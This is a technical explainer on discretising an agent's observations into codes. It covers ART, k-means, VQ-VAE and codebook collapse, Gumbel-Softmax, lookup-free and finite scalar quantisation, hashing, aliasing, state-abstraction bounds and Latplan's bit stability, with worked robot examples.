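The encoder finds its own categories, but the designer still influences them heavily. The designer sets the number of codes in k-means or a self-organising map, while in ART the designer sets the vigilance and the number of codes follows from the data. Brito da Silva and colleagues note in their survey that ART therefore replaces one selection problem with another, and that people often choose the vigilance by trial and error.

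The right vigilance depends on which differences matter to the agent. Suppose the robot divides its strip outputs by 100 and feeds them to fuzzy ART, so that d = 4. At a vigilance of 0.9, a box can reach a size of 0.4. A single category could then cover both a blank wall, (0, 0, 0, 0), and a charger to the left, (0, 0.4, 0, 0), and the robot could not use its code to decide whether to turn. At 0.95 the limit is 0.2, which separates the two. But a charger straight ahead then needs at least four codes if its contrast with the wall varies between 40 and 80 units over the day, because each box covers a range of only 10 units. The robot would have to learn to drive forward separately for each code. At very high vigilance, every category is a single stored example and the agent can hardly generalise.

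In *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters*, Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019) use two vigilance levels to ease this trade-off. The high level keeps each box small, and the lower one determines which boxes belong to the same cluster. In an earlier version that they describe, an input that fails the strict test but passes the loose one gets a new box in the winner's cluster. Several boxes can then share one code and together cover a cluster of almost any shape. This could give the robot one code for a charger straight ahead in many kinds of light, provided that the clusters for different positions stay separate.

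The distance measure matters just as much. Suppose a k-means encoder has learned the prototypes (0, 80, 80, 0) for a bright charger straight ahead and (0, 40, 0, 0) for a dim charger further left. At half the light, the charger straight ahead gives (0, 40, 40, 0). The Euclidean distance from this input is 57 to the first prototype and 40 to the second, so the encoder assigns it the code for "further left". Comparing only the directions of the vectors avoids this mistake, since the input and the first prototype point the same way. But then faint noise of (0, 1, 1, 0) on a blank wall also gets the code for a charger straight ahead, because the comparison ignores contrast. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the codes should represent contrast.

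### Order of presentation

An encoder that learns from one input at a time can form different categories when the same inputs arrive in a different order. For example, in fuzzy ART with one feature, a vigilance of 0.75 and β = 1, no category can span more than 0.25. The inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, in that order, produce two categories, {0.1, 0.3} and {0.5, 0.7}. In the order 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, the first two inputs form a category that cannot expand to include either 0.1 or 0.7, so the encoder produces three categories, {0.3, 0.5}, {0.1} and {0.7}.

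The order in which a robot receives inputs depends on its path, so two identical robots that start in different corners of a room may learn different codebooks. A policy table copied from one to the other could then fail even though the room and camera are unchanged. Online k-means has the same order dependence as ART, and the result of batch k-means depends on where the prototypes start.

The ART literature offers several remedies:

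- Sorting the inputs first. Brito da Silva and colleagues used a technique called visual assessment of cluster tendency, which arranges the data so that similar items follow each other. In the example above, this would give the order with two categories (or its reverse). It requires all the data at the start, so a robot learning on the move cannot use it.
- Merging afterwards. Brito da Silva and colleagues also added a second ART system that takes the categories of the first as its inputs and combines similar ones. This works online, but any policy table would need updating whenever two codes became one.
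- Splitting or deleting categories that turn out to be badly placed.
- Voting among several networks that saw the data in different orders. Researchers have mainly used this with supervised versions such as ARTMAP, which ties categories to labels.

Brito da Silva and colleagues tested sorting and merging on 30 benchmark data sets. With inputs in random order, their two-vigilance system followed by merging did significantly better than the best other ART systems. When they sorted the inputs first, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that much of the advantage came from repairing the effects of a bad order. Even without sorting, they found no significant difference between their online system and offline k-means. They used clustering benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the codes would help an agent to act. The survey still lists order dependence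 as an open problem.

### Recent uses

K-means is still commonly used to organise large collections of data. In 2025 Oriane Siméoni and colleagues at Meta used several levels of k-means to select training images for DINOv3, an image encoder, from a pool of about 17 billion. Clustering let them sample more evenly across kinds of image, so that the most common kinds did not dominate.

In agents and their encoders, competitive categorisation now appears mostly as part of a larger neural network, as in vector-quantised autoencoders. Liu's eight-entry codebook for V-JEPA 2 (2026) is a small example. Some systems, such as Scannell and colleagues' fixed-grid agent (2025), choose the nearest code but never move a prototype.

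ART has a smaller following, and a few groups produce much of the research. In 2025 Niklas Melton and colleagues, including two who co-wrote the survey, published Deep ARTMAP, which stacks ART modules to learn categories at several levels of detail.

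## Discrete codes trained inside neural networks

A winner-take-all encoder learns its prototypes but not the filters that produce its input vectors. No later stage can recover information that the filters remove, so many encoders learn their filters and categories together in one neural network. This is difficult because choosing a discrete category is not differentiable, so standard backpropagation gives the filters no useful gradient through that step.

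### Why choosing a code blocks learning

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If a codebook has just two values, 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.6 for some image, the nearest code is 1. The code stays the same if a small change in the weights moves the output to 0.59 or 0.61, so the error doesn't change and its gradient is zero. At 0.5 the code flips and the error jumps, which gives no usable gradient either, so gradient descent can't be used to work out which way to move the encoder's weights.

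### The vector-quantised autoencoder

The best-known way around this is the vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce the input from a compressed version of it. One training step of a VQ-VAE works as follows:

1. Encoding: the encoder turns the image x into a vector z. A large image gives a whole grid of vectors, one for each patch.
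2. Lookup: the nearest of the K codebook vectors, e, takes the place of z, and its index is the code.
3. Decoding: the decoder receives e and produces a reconstruction x̂.
4. Straight-through gradient: training computes the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to e and copies it unchanged to z, as if the lookup had not happened. From there it flows back into the encoder as usual.

In the two-code example, let the decoder multiply the code by 40 to get the brightness of a strip, whose true value is 10. The output 0.6 gives code 1 and a brightness of 40, so the squared error is 900. Its gradient with respect to the code is 2 × 40 × (40 − 10) = 2,400. If training copies this to the encoder's output and takes a step of 0.0001 times the gradient, the output falls by 0.24 to 0.36. The nearest code is now 0 and the error drops to 100. (In a real network the weights move, and the output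 follows.)

The copied gradient only approximates the effect of changing the code. If the true brightness is 30, code 1 is the better choice, with an error of 100 against 900. But code 1's brightness of 40 is still too high, so the gradient pushes the encoder's output down until the code flips to 0, then pushes it back up. The encoder can keep switching between the two codes until the decoder learns a better brightness for code 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes straight-through gradients as biased but effective.

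Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖².

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, so the codebook term, ‖sg[z] − e‖², moves the chosen vector towards the encoder's output. The commitment term, β‖z − sg[e]‖², pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen vector, because the outputs could otherwise keep growing faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and found that the results barely changed for values from 0.1 to 2.

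"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" (van den Oord et al., 2017) describes a neural network that compressed colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels into grids of 32 × 32 codes, each drawn from a codebook of 512. Each code takes 9 bits, so an image shrinks from 393,216 bits to 9,216. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

### The codebook update is competitive learning

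The codebook term moves only the winner, and moves it towards the input, which is the winner-take-all learning step. Many VQ-VAEs replace this term with moving averages. For each code, the program keeps a running count N of how many encoder outputs chose it and a running sum m of those outputs. If n outputs choose the code in the current batch, the update is

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n, m ← γm + (1 − γ) Σz, e ← m/N,

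with γ typically 0.99. Some algebra turns this into

e ← e + η(z̄ − e), with η = (1 − γ)n/N,

where z̄ is the average of the n outputs and N is the updated count. This is the competitive learning rule again, with a learning rate that each code sets for itself. A code that wins equally often in every batch has η = 0.01, while a code that has been idle for a long time has a small count and jumps almost all the way to its next inputs.

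Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen*, point out that this method is Kohonen's map with the neighbourhood shrunk to zero, or online k-means. They also found that its results can depend heavily on the starting counts. Standard programs start every count at 0. If a code wins no inputs in the first batch, the program substitutes a count of about 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, which multiplies the code's starting vector by about 100,000. With counts starting at 0, two runs of ten networks each on small photographs gave average reconstruction errors (in thousandths) of 52.1 and 148.7. Starting the counts at 1 gave a consistent 51.9.

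Giving each code neighbours on a grid made these details unimportant. For instance, when the program left the averages of idle codes unchanged, the standard method's error rose to 68.3 even with the better starting counts, while the Kohonen version's stayed at 52.1. When both methods had good settings, their final errors differed little. The neighbours also made the numbering meaningful. Shifting every index by one turned the standard method's reconstructions into noise, but the Kohonen version's remained recognisable.

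### Codebook collapse

As in ordinary competitive learning, a code that never wins stays where it is. But here the encoder also changes during training, so its outputs can drift away from unused codes, and the commitment term pulls them towards codes that already win. Often only a small part of the codebook remains in use, which is called codebook collapse.

The usual measure is perplexity, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the codes in bits. It is the number of equally common codes that would have the same entropy. The small robot's codes have an entropy of 2.5 bits, so their perplexity is 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7. The simpler measure of usage counts every code that occurs at least once, here 9 out of 16, so it can be high even when a few codes account for most occurrences.

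Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) found in *Finite Scalar Quantization* that standard vector quantisation never used more than about 1,000 codes with codebooks larger than 2,048, even with a penalty meant to prevent this. In a depth-estimation system with 4,096 codes, switching off the usual remedy for unused codes cut usage from 99% to 0.78%, or about 32 codes. The depth error rose only from 0.468 to 0.490, though the predicted depth maps had jagged edges. Leaving codes unused therefore wastes capacity, but the harm depends on how much capacity the task needs.

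Researchers have tried many remedies:

- Reseeding idle codes, as in competitive categorisation, or replacing them with slightly altered copies of busy ones.
- Adding an entropy term to the loss that rewards even use of the codebook.
- Comparing vectors in only a few dimensions and scaling them all to the same length, so that idle codes are less likely to lie far from the data.
- Moving all the codes together. *2D Gaussians Meet Visual Tokenizer* (2025) describes a system with 100,000 frozen vectors from an already trained vision network, in which training adjusts only a small network that projects them into place. It used 99% of its codes.
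- Sending gradients to every code and not only to the winner, as index backpropagation does.

Fixing the codes in advance is a more radical remedy, and it leads to bit strings and grids.

### Gumbel-Softmax

Gumbel-Softmax avoids the hard choice during training by blending the categories. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) described it in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The encoder outputs a probability πᵢ for each category. To sample from these probabilities, one can add random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and pick the largest sum. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the noise but replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth function:

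yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a one-hot vector. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and noise values of 0.1, 1.8 and −0.3, the second category has the highest score. The output is (0.35, 0.37, 0.28) at τ = 10, (0.38, 0.59, 0.04) at τ = 1, and (0.01, 0.99, 0.00) at τ = 0.1. Lowering τ makes the codes more nearly discrete but the gradients noisier, so training usually starts with a high τ and lowers it gradually. With two categories per variable, the result is a bit string, which is the form the planning system Latplan uses.

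Jang and colleagues reached a loss of 101.5 on a standard handwritten-digit test with 20 variables of 10 categories each, compared with 110.9 for plain straight-through gradients. Their straight-through variant, which passes a true one-hot vector forwards and uses the smooth version only for the gradient, reached 107.8.

Blending is risky because the decoder may learn to use the in-between values. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) give an example in which a unit outputs 0.6 for one image and 0.7 for another. The decoder can reconstruct both images perfectly, but both values round to 1, so the difference is lost. They added random noise to the units during training so that only widely separated values were useful to the decoder. Van den Oord and colleagues could not train a related relaxation from scratch for the same reason. Irie and colleagues' softmax versions of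 Kohonen's map reconstructed images poorly once the codes were made discrete for testing.

### Signs and grids

*Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) introduced lookup-free quantisation, which turns each positive encoder output into a 1 and each negative one into a 0. If the robot had a trained encoder that produced the outputs (−0.7, 0.4, 1.2, −0.1), its code would be 0110. This resembles the robot's four threshold tests, except that training decides what each bit responds to. The codebook is the set of all bit strings of a given length, so there are no vectors to store or search. A conventional codebook of 2¹⁸ codes with 256 numbers each would hold 67 million numbers, whereas lookup-free quantisation needs only 18 sign tests to produce one of 2¹⁸ codes.

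The sign function has no useful gradient either, so training copies the gradient straight through. Nothing in this makes the encoder vary all its bits, and an extra loss term encourages it to do so:

L_entropy = E[H(q(z))] − H(E[q(z)]).

The first part is the average uncertainty about the code of a single input, and the second is the uncertainty about the code over all inputs together. A bit that is clearly 1 for half of the inputs and clearly 0 for the rest scores 0 − 1 = −1, the best possible score. A bit that is always 1 scores 0, and so does a bit that is undecided for every input.

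*WeTok* (2025) notes that computing the second part takes a lot of memory for long bit strings. Binary spherical quantisation saves memory by treating each bit separately, but this approximation reduces accuracy. For example, two bits that are always equal can each look perfect on their own, yet together they take only two of their four possible values.

Finite scalar quantisation allows more than two values per dimension. Mentzer and colleagues squash each encoder output into a limited range and round it to an integer, again with a straight-through gradient. For five levels, the squashing function is 2 tanh(z), whose output rounds to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. To replace a codebook of about 1,024 codes, they recommend four dimensions with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes. With these levels, the encoder output (1.0, 0.4, −1.1, 0.1) becomes (2, 1, −2, 0). Counting the levels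 from zero gives (6, 3, 0, 2), so the index is 6 + 3 × 8 + 0 × 40 + 2 × 200 = 430.

This method needs neither a codebook term nor a commitment term, because its grid is fixed and the encoder's outputs cannot grow beyond it. Spreading images over more codes lowers the reconstruction error, so the encoder learns to use nearly all of them. In an image generator, the method scored close to vector quantisation (an error score of 4.53 against 4.51) and used 100% of its codes, compared with 81% for vector quantisation. Vector quantisation was slightly better at reconstruction with small codebooks, probably because it can place its codes anywhere.

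A fixed grid works nearly as well as a learned codebook, which casts doubt on the idea that the codebook is a vocabulary of visual concepts. Mentzer and colleagues looked for codes that stand for a fixed concept and found no evidence of any with either method. For speech, however, van den Oord and colleagues assigned each of 128 learned codes to its most likely phoneme and identified 49.3% of phonemes correctly, against 7.2% for random codes. One possible reason for the difference is that each speech code covered 40 milliseconds, which is not much shorter than a phoneme, whereas a visual object usually spans many patches.

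### Random hashing

An encoder can also produce a bit string without learning anything. SimHash, which Tang and colleagues used, multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers and keeps the sign of each of the k results as one bit. Two inputs whose vectors are at an angle θ differ on each bit with probability θ/180°, so similar inputs tend to share a code.

Tang and colleagues used the codes to encourage exploration. Their agent counted how often it had seen each code and received a bonus of β/√n on the nth visit, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth of the bonus for the first. The agent reached the goal in all four simulated control tasks with rare rewards, while the same learning algorithm with only random noise in its actions never did.

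Results on Atari games were mixed. Hashing raw pixels raised the score in *Freeway* from 16.5 to 31.6 but left it at 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are especially rare. In that game, hashing a hand-designed summary of the screen scored 238, and hashing the rounded outputs of a trained autoencoder scored 75. An earlier method, which used a learned model to estimate how likely each screen was, had scored 3,439. The autoencoder also created a problem, because its codes changed as it learned while the old counts stayed in the table. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by training the autoencoder slowly or hashing its output down to very few bits.

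Random weights treat all pixels as equally important. In the small robot's camera, the pixel vectors for a blank wall of brightness 100 and the same wall with a charger bar 40 units brighter are only 9° apart. Four random bits on the raw pixels would have an 82% chance of giving both scenes the same code. With 64 bits the chance falls to 4%, but then irrelevant small changes also produce new codes.

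### The methods compared

| Method | What is learned | What is fixed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | encoder, decoder, codebook vectors | number of codes | codebook collapse |
| Gumbel-Softmax | encoder, decoder | number of variables and categories | decoder relies on blends that later disappear |
| Lookup-free | encoder, decoder | the set of all bit strings | constant or duplicate bits |
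| Finite scalar | encoder, decoder | grid of levels | uneven use of a grid that can't adapt |
| Random hashing | nothing | random weights | merges scenes that differ in a small but important detail |

Chalcroft (2026), in *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, compared three of these with the same encoder and decoder design and equal codebook sizes, on chest X-rays of 64 × 64 pixels. These are the results for 4,096 codes, with perplexities calculated from the entropies that Chalcroft reports:

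| Method | Pixel accuracy (dB) | Structural similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation | 29.4 | 0.925 | about 4,000 |
| Lookup-free | 28.6 | 0.904 | about 4,060 |
| Finite scalar | 29.7 | 0.916 | about 2,640 |

All three methods used every code at least once. The finite scalar method had the best pixel accuracy despite its low perplexity, so how evenly a method uses its codebook is a poor measure of quality on its own. The ranking also depended on the network that used the codes. When Chalcroft trained two types of generator to produce new images from the codes, lookup-free and finite scalar quantisation swapped places between them, and this held up over three training runs. Something similar probably happens with world models, which also have to predict codes, so agent designers would do well to test an encoder together with the network that uses it.

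Learned codebooks have caught up at larger sizes. Open-MAGVIT2, an open-source lookup-free encoder, reached 100% usage of 262,144 (2¹⁸) codes in 2024, when ordinary learned codebooks of that size still tended to collapse. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) reports full usage of a learned codebook of the same size and better reconstructions than Open-MAGVIT2, although the new method's developers made the comparison themselves. *LGQ* (2026) also returns to learned codes, on the grounds that a fixed grid cannot adapt to data that vary more in some directions than in others.

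Larger codebooks do not always help the models trained on their codes. In *Language Model Beats Diffusion*, enlarging a conventional codebook kept improving reconstructions, but the images generated from the codes improved at first and then got worse. Lookup-free codes did not show this decline over the range tested. *SNCE* (2026) still describes training a generator on a large codebook as difficult. Another option is to use several small codebooks, for example with each one encoding the error left by those before it. Two codebooks of 1,024 codes each give about a million combinations. But *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) notes that the gains can level off as the number of codebooks grows.

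### Where continuous vectors are preferred

Discrete codes suit generators built like language models, which predict one item at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, more often work on continuous vectors, and Chalcroft describes them as dominant in medical imaging. The best continuous encoder in that comparison reached a pixel accuracy of 34.4 dB, well above every discrete encoder, but it stored 8,192 bits per image, while the discrete encoders stored 640 to 768. The smallest continuous encoder stored 1,024 bits and reached only 24.6 dB, below every discrete encoder. Storage is a rough measure for continuous vectors, which may carry much less information than their bits allow, but much of the continuous advantage seems to come from storing more bits.

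Language-based systems also now do more of their internal work in continuous vectors. In their survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list planning, perception, memory and communication between agents among the uses. They argue that converting every intermediate result into discrete words loses detail and takes time, though they acknowledge that people can read words but not vectors. People can't read learned image codes either, because a code's number, such as 430, doesn't show what the code stands for.

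## What discretisation loses

An encoder can merge situations that call for different actions into one code, which removes information the agent needs. It can also split a single situation over several codes. This keeps the information, but the agent has to learn about each code separately because it has no indication that they stand for the same thing.

### How much information the code leaves out

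The data-processing inequality applies to every encoder. If F is a world feature, X is the image and the encoder computes the code C from X alone, then

I(F;C) ≤ I(F;X).

The code C cannot carry more information about the feature F than the image X does. The code adds nothing about the feature for someone who already has the image, so the two together carry I(F;X) bits about it. This total also equals I(F;C) + I(F;X|C), where I(F;X|C) is what the image would still reveal about the feature to someone who already knew the code. That second term is never negative, and it is the information about the feature that the encoder loses.

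In the 800 frames from the room with the sunlit door frame, the small robot's code carries 0.75 bits about whether the charger is in view. If the door frame and the charger bar are always 40 units brighter than the wall, the strip outputs before the threshold tests (80 against 40) carry the full 1 bit, so the tests lose 0.25 bits.

For a single number, the loss can also be expressed as an error. A uniform quantiser divides the range into bins of width Δ and replaces each value with the middle of its bin. If the values are spread evenly within the bins, the error e is equally likely to lie anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and its mean square is

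(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12,

where the integral runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. Sorting brightness from 0 to 255 into four bins gives Δ = 64, a mean squared error of 341 and a root-mean-square error of about 18.5 units. Each additional bit doubles the number of bins and cuts the mean squared error to a quarter.

Individual cases vary widely around this average. Brightness values of 63 and 64 get different codes, while 64 and 127 get the same one. A charger bar of brightness 110 disappears against a wall of 70 because both fall into the second bin, but a bar of 140 remains visible against a wall of 100, though the difference is 40 in both cases.

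### Which details survive

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits per input that keeps the average error within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

Here X̂ is the reconstruction, d measures the error and the minimum is over all ways of encoding. If X is Gaussian with variance σ² and d is the squared error, then R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ². As with the uniform quantiser, each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

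The designer must choose the distortion measure d, and average pixel error is often a poor choice for an agent. Suppose a warning light at the top of a staircase takes up one of the robot's 64 pixels and is 40 units brighter than its surroundings. An encoder that leaves it out adds only 40²/64 = 25 to the mean squared error. Ignoring a 10-unit change in the whole wall's brightness adds 100. If the encoder has room for only one of the two, minimising pixel error means encoding the change in the wall and dropping the warning light.

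In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported that their autoencoder, which used continuous vectors, reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one video game but missed road tiles that mattered for driving in another.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, replaces reconstruction error with information about a chosen feature. The encoder minimises

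I(X;C) − β I(C;F),

where β sets how many bits of code it is worth spending on one bit about F. In the 800-frame example, the three codes 0110, 0000 and 0100 have an entropy of 1.56 bits and carry 0.75 bits about the charger. Merging 0100 with 0000 reduces these numbers to 0.95 and 0.55, so the merge is worthwhile if β is below about 3.

Merging 0100 with 0110 gives the same numbers, but the robot should turn left on 0100 and drive forward on 0110. If it also turns left on 0000 to search for its charger, it can merge 0100 with 0000 without changing its actions. The objective would reflect this if F were the best action instead of the presence of the charger. However, someone has to supply F during training, and an agent that is still learning does not know the best action.

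### Aliasing

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two places that share a code. Turning left pays 1 in one place and 0 in the other, and turning right does the reverse. A policy without memory must use the same probability p of turning left in both places, so it earns

½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5

on average, whatever p is. A code with one more bit to tell the places apart would allow it to earn 1. More training can't close the gap, because the agent's estimate that each action is worth 0.5 is already correct. The robot is in this position when it sees 0000, its charger is just outside the left or right edge of the image and it has time for only one turn.

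A finer code helps only if the image contains the difference, so no encoder can help when a charger is outside the image. A fifth test, for outputs above 60, would be enough to tell the door frame from the bar in the 800 frames, but it would double the number of codes the robot has to learn actions for.

An agent can use memory to distinguish situations that produce the same code. If the code was 1000 just before it became 0000, the charger probably moved out of the image on the left, while 0001 followed by 0000 suggests it moved out on the right. A table indexed by the previous code, the last action and the current code needs 16 × 3 × 16 = 768 rows instead of 16, and most of them would be useless.

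Another approach is to add distinctions only where experience shows a need for them. In 1992 Lonnie Chrisman described an agent that learns a model with hidden states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its outcomes depend on something the state leaves out. Andrew McCallum pointed out in 1993 that many such differences don't affect reward. His method splits a state only if the return that follows depends on how the agent got there. With this method, the agent in the two-place example can learn to tell the places apart and earn 1 if it always reaches one from a corridor and the other from a hall. It can't do this if it reaches both by the same route, because its history is then the same in both places.

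### Harmless merges

Merging states usually does no harm, and an agent could not generalise without it. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the ways of merging states into five classes, from strictest to loosest. In their setting, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

| What merged states have in common | Is the best policy for the merged problem also optimal in the original? |
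|---|---|
| For every action, the same reward and the same chance of reaching each merged group | yes |
| The same value for every action under every policy | yes |
| The same value for every action under optimal play | yes |
| A shared best action with the same value | yes |
| A shared best action | not always |

In the last row's case, the robot can misjudge what its actions are worth, even though a policy table with one entry per code could still hold the right action everywhere. Suppose the robot stands at a fork. Turning left leads to a corridor with a good charger, worth 1, and turning right leads to one with a weak charger, worth 0.2. Both corridors give the code 0110, and driving forward is best in both. A robot that has visited them equally often will value 0110 at the average, 0.6, so left and right look equally good at the fork.

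Exact equality is rare in practice. In 2016 David Abel and colleagues proved bounds for states that are only approximately alike. If the optimal values of every action differ by at most ε between merged states, then planning with the codes loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

in value from any starting state, where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that is optimal for the merged problem, whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages over the merged states. It also assumes that the encoder works from the full state. The bound therefore covers what the encoder discards but not what the camera never saw.

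The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, and the largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the bound to 200, but no policy can earn more than 100. The small robot earns a single reward of 1 for docking, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.005. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound.

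### One situation, several codes

Splitting often occurs when a filter output is close to the threshold. Suppose the charger is straight ahead in a dim room, and the filter output is 31 in each of the two middle strips, just above the threshold of 30. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 then puts each output below the threshold 31% of the time. If the errors are independent, the robot gets 0110 in about 48% of frames and 0100, 0010 or 0000 in the rest. These codes also stand for other situations, so the split produces aliasing as well.

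A learned policy may cope with an occasional wrong code, because it gets a new code with the next frame. Work on Latplan showed that wrong codes cause much more trouble for planning programs that treat codes as exact symbols.

### How Latplan plans from images

A classical planner is a program that receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which say what it changes. People usually write these lists by hand. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, introduced Latplan to produce them from pictures. Its training data are pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after one move, with no labels. It then works as follows:

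1. Encoding: an autoencoder with Gumbel-Softmax units turns each image into a bit string. The planner treats each bit as a statement that is either true or false.
2. Action model: a program or a neural network works out from the pairs of bit strings which moves exist and what they change.
3. Search: a user supplies an image of the starting position and one of the goal. Latplan encodes both, and the planner looks for a path between the two bit strings.
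4. Decoding: the decoder turns each bit string along the path back into an image, so that a person can follow the plan.

Asai and Fukunaga explain why hashing the pixels would not be enough. Two slightly different pictures of the same position should get the same bit string, the bits should be able to describe positions the encoder has never seen, and the decoder must be able to turn the bits back into pictures.

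The simplest action model stores each observed move as a separate action. A change from 0011 to 0101 becomes an action that applies only to 0011, sets the second bit and clears the third. The model does not generalise, so it needs every possible move as input, and the eight-tile sliding puzzle has 967,680. Asai and Fukunaga used it as an oracle to test the bit strings on their own. Latplan then found a shortest plan of 31 moves for the hardest starting positions, in versions of the puzzle made from handwritten digits and from photographs.

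The learned action model uses a second autoencoder, which receives the bit strings before and after a move and has to reconstruct the second string from the first plus one of 128 labels. The first string is already available, so the label only has to encode what changed, such as a particular tile sliding up. Another network learns to reject impossible moves, which is difficult because nobody can photograph one. Asai and Fukunaga therefore applied every label to every known position and trained the network to separate real moves from this mixture of possible and impossible ones.

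Latplan, using the learned model and a three-minute limit, solved 72 to 100 of 100 problems in each of five puzzles when the start was seven random steps from the goal. At 14 steps, it solved 6 to 75. Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to timeouts, since each search step has to run several neural networks.

The extended journal version of *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) removed this bottleneck by restricting each action to setting some bits and clearing others in the same way wherever it applies. Latplan could then write its actions in a standard planning language and pass them to an existing planner with efficient search methods. Training the network to run moves backwards as well as forwards allowed it to learn preconditions. The system still needs evenly sampled examples and a full view of the puzzle, and it has to be retrained when new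 objects appear.

### Bits that flip

Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some of Latplan's bits changed at random even when the picture stayed the same. They called this the symbol stability problem.

The encoder gives each bit a probability of being true and then samples its value. An autoencoder often has more bits than it needs, and the decoder learns to ignore the spare ones, so the reconstruction error doesn't keep their probabilities away from 0.5. The reconstructed picture looks perfect, but the bit string differs from one encoding of the same image to the next. Asai and Kajino stopped the sampling after training and always took the more probable value, so identical images gave identical codes. But a bit with a probability of 0.51 still flips if a little camera noise moves it to 0.49.

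A planner treats a code with a flipped bit as a new state. If five bits vary at random, one position can produce up to 32 different codes, and the planner may search from each because it cannot recognise them as the same place.

Bit flips can also disconnect the search graph. Suppose the only recorded move from a position starts at 1010, but a noisy picture of the same position gives 1011. The oracle model requires all bits to match, so the planner finds no move from 1011 and fails at once. A flipped bit in the goal image's code can likewise make the goal unreachable.

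### An accidental sign error

A standard Gumbel-Softmax autoencoder makes the problem worse. Besides reconstruction error, its loss has a term that pulls the probability q of each bit towards a target, usually a fair coin. Measured in bits, this term is

1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of a bit that is true with probability q. The term is 0 at q = 0.5 and 0.92 at q = 0.99, so minimising it favours random bits.

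Asai and Kajino found that this term had the wrong sign in Latplan's program. Training had therefore maximised it, which pushed the bits towards clear decisions, and they concluded that this mistake had been essential to Latplan's early success. They compared encoders by adding noise to each image 100 times and measuring how much the bits varied. With 100 bits on the digit puzzle, the average variance per bit was 0.084 with the correct sign and 0.0086 with the wrong one. The difference was much smaller on some other puzzles.

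Even a flip rate of 0.0086 per bit is high for a planner. If flips were independent and equally likely for every bit, all 100 bits would take their usual values in only about 42% of encodings.

### The zero-suppressed encoder

Asai and Kajino then added a penalty for every true bit:

loss = original Latplan loss + α × (number of true bits).

A bit can stay at 1 if this lowers the reconstruction error by more than the penalty. If the decoder ignores a bit, setting it to 1 doesn't reduce the error, so the penalty pushes it to 0. The penalty was too strong early in training, so it was switched on only after a third of the training time.

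With α = 0.7, the variance on the digit puzzle fell to 0.0000037. The number of bits that ever changed fell from 100 to 51, although about 18.5 bits would be enough to identify every arrangement of the tiles. In a puzzle with a 4 × 4 grid of lights, the encoder used 16 of its 100 bits, the minimum for 16 lights that can each be on or off.

To see whether this helped planning, Asai and Kajino gave Latplan 20 problems from each of five puzzles. With the oracle model and clean images, both encoders solved all 100. With strong Gaussian noise on the start and goal images, they solved:

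| Action model and encoder | 36 bits | 64 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, original encoder | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Oracle, zero-suppressed | 43 | 48 | 33 |
| Learned, original encoder | 47 | 29 | 24 |
| Learned, zero-suppressed | 71 | 81 | 62 |

With the oracle model, each search finished in a fraction of a second, so Asai and Kajino concluded that the failures came from start or goal codes disconnected from the rest of the graph. The learned model did better than the oracle under noise, probably because it can propose moves from a bit string it has never seen.

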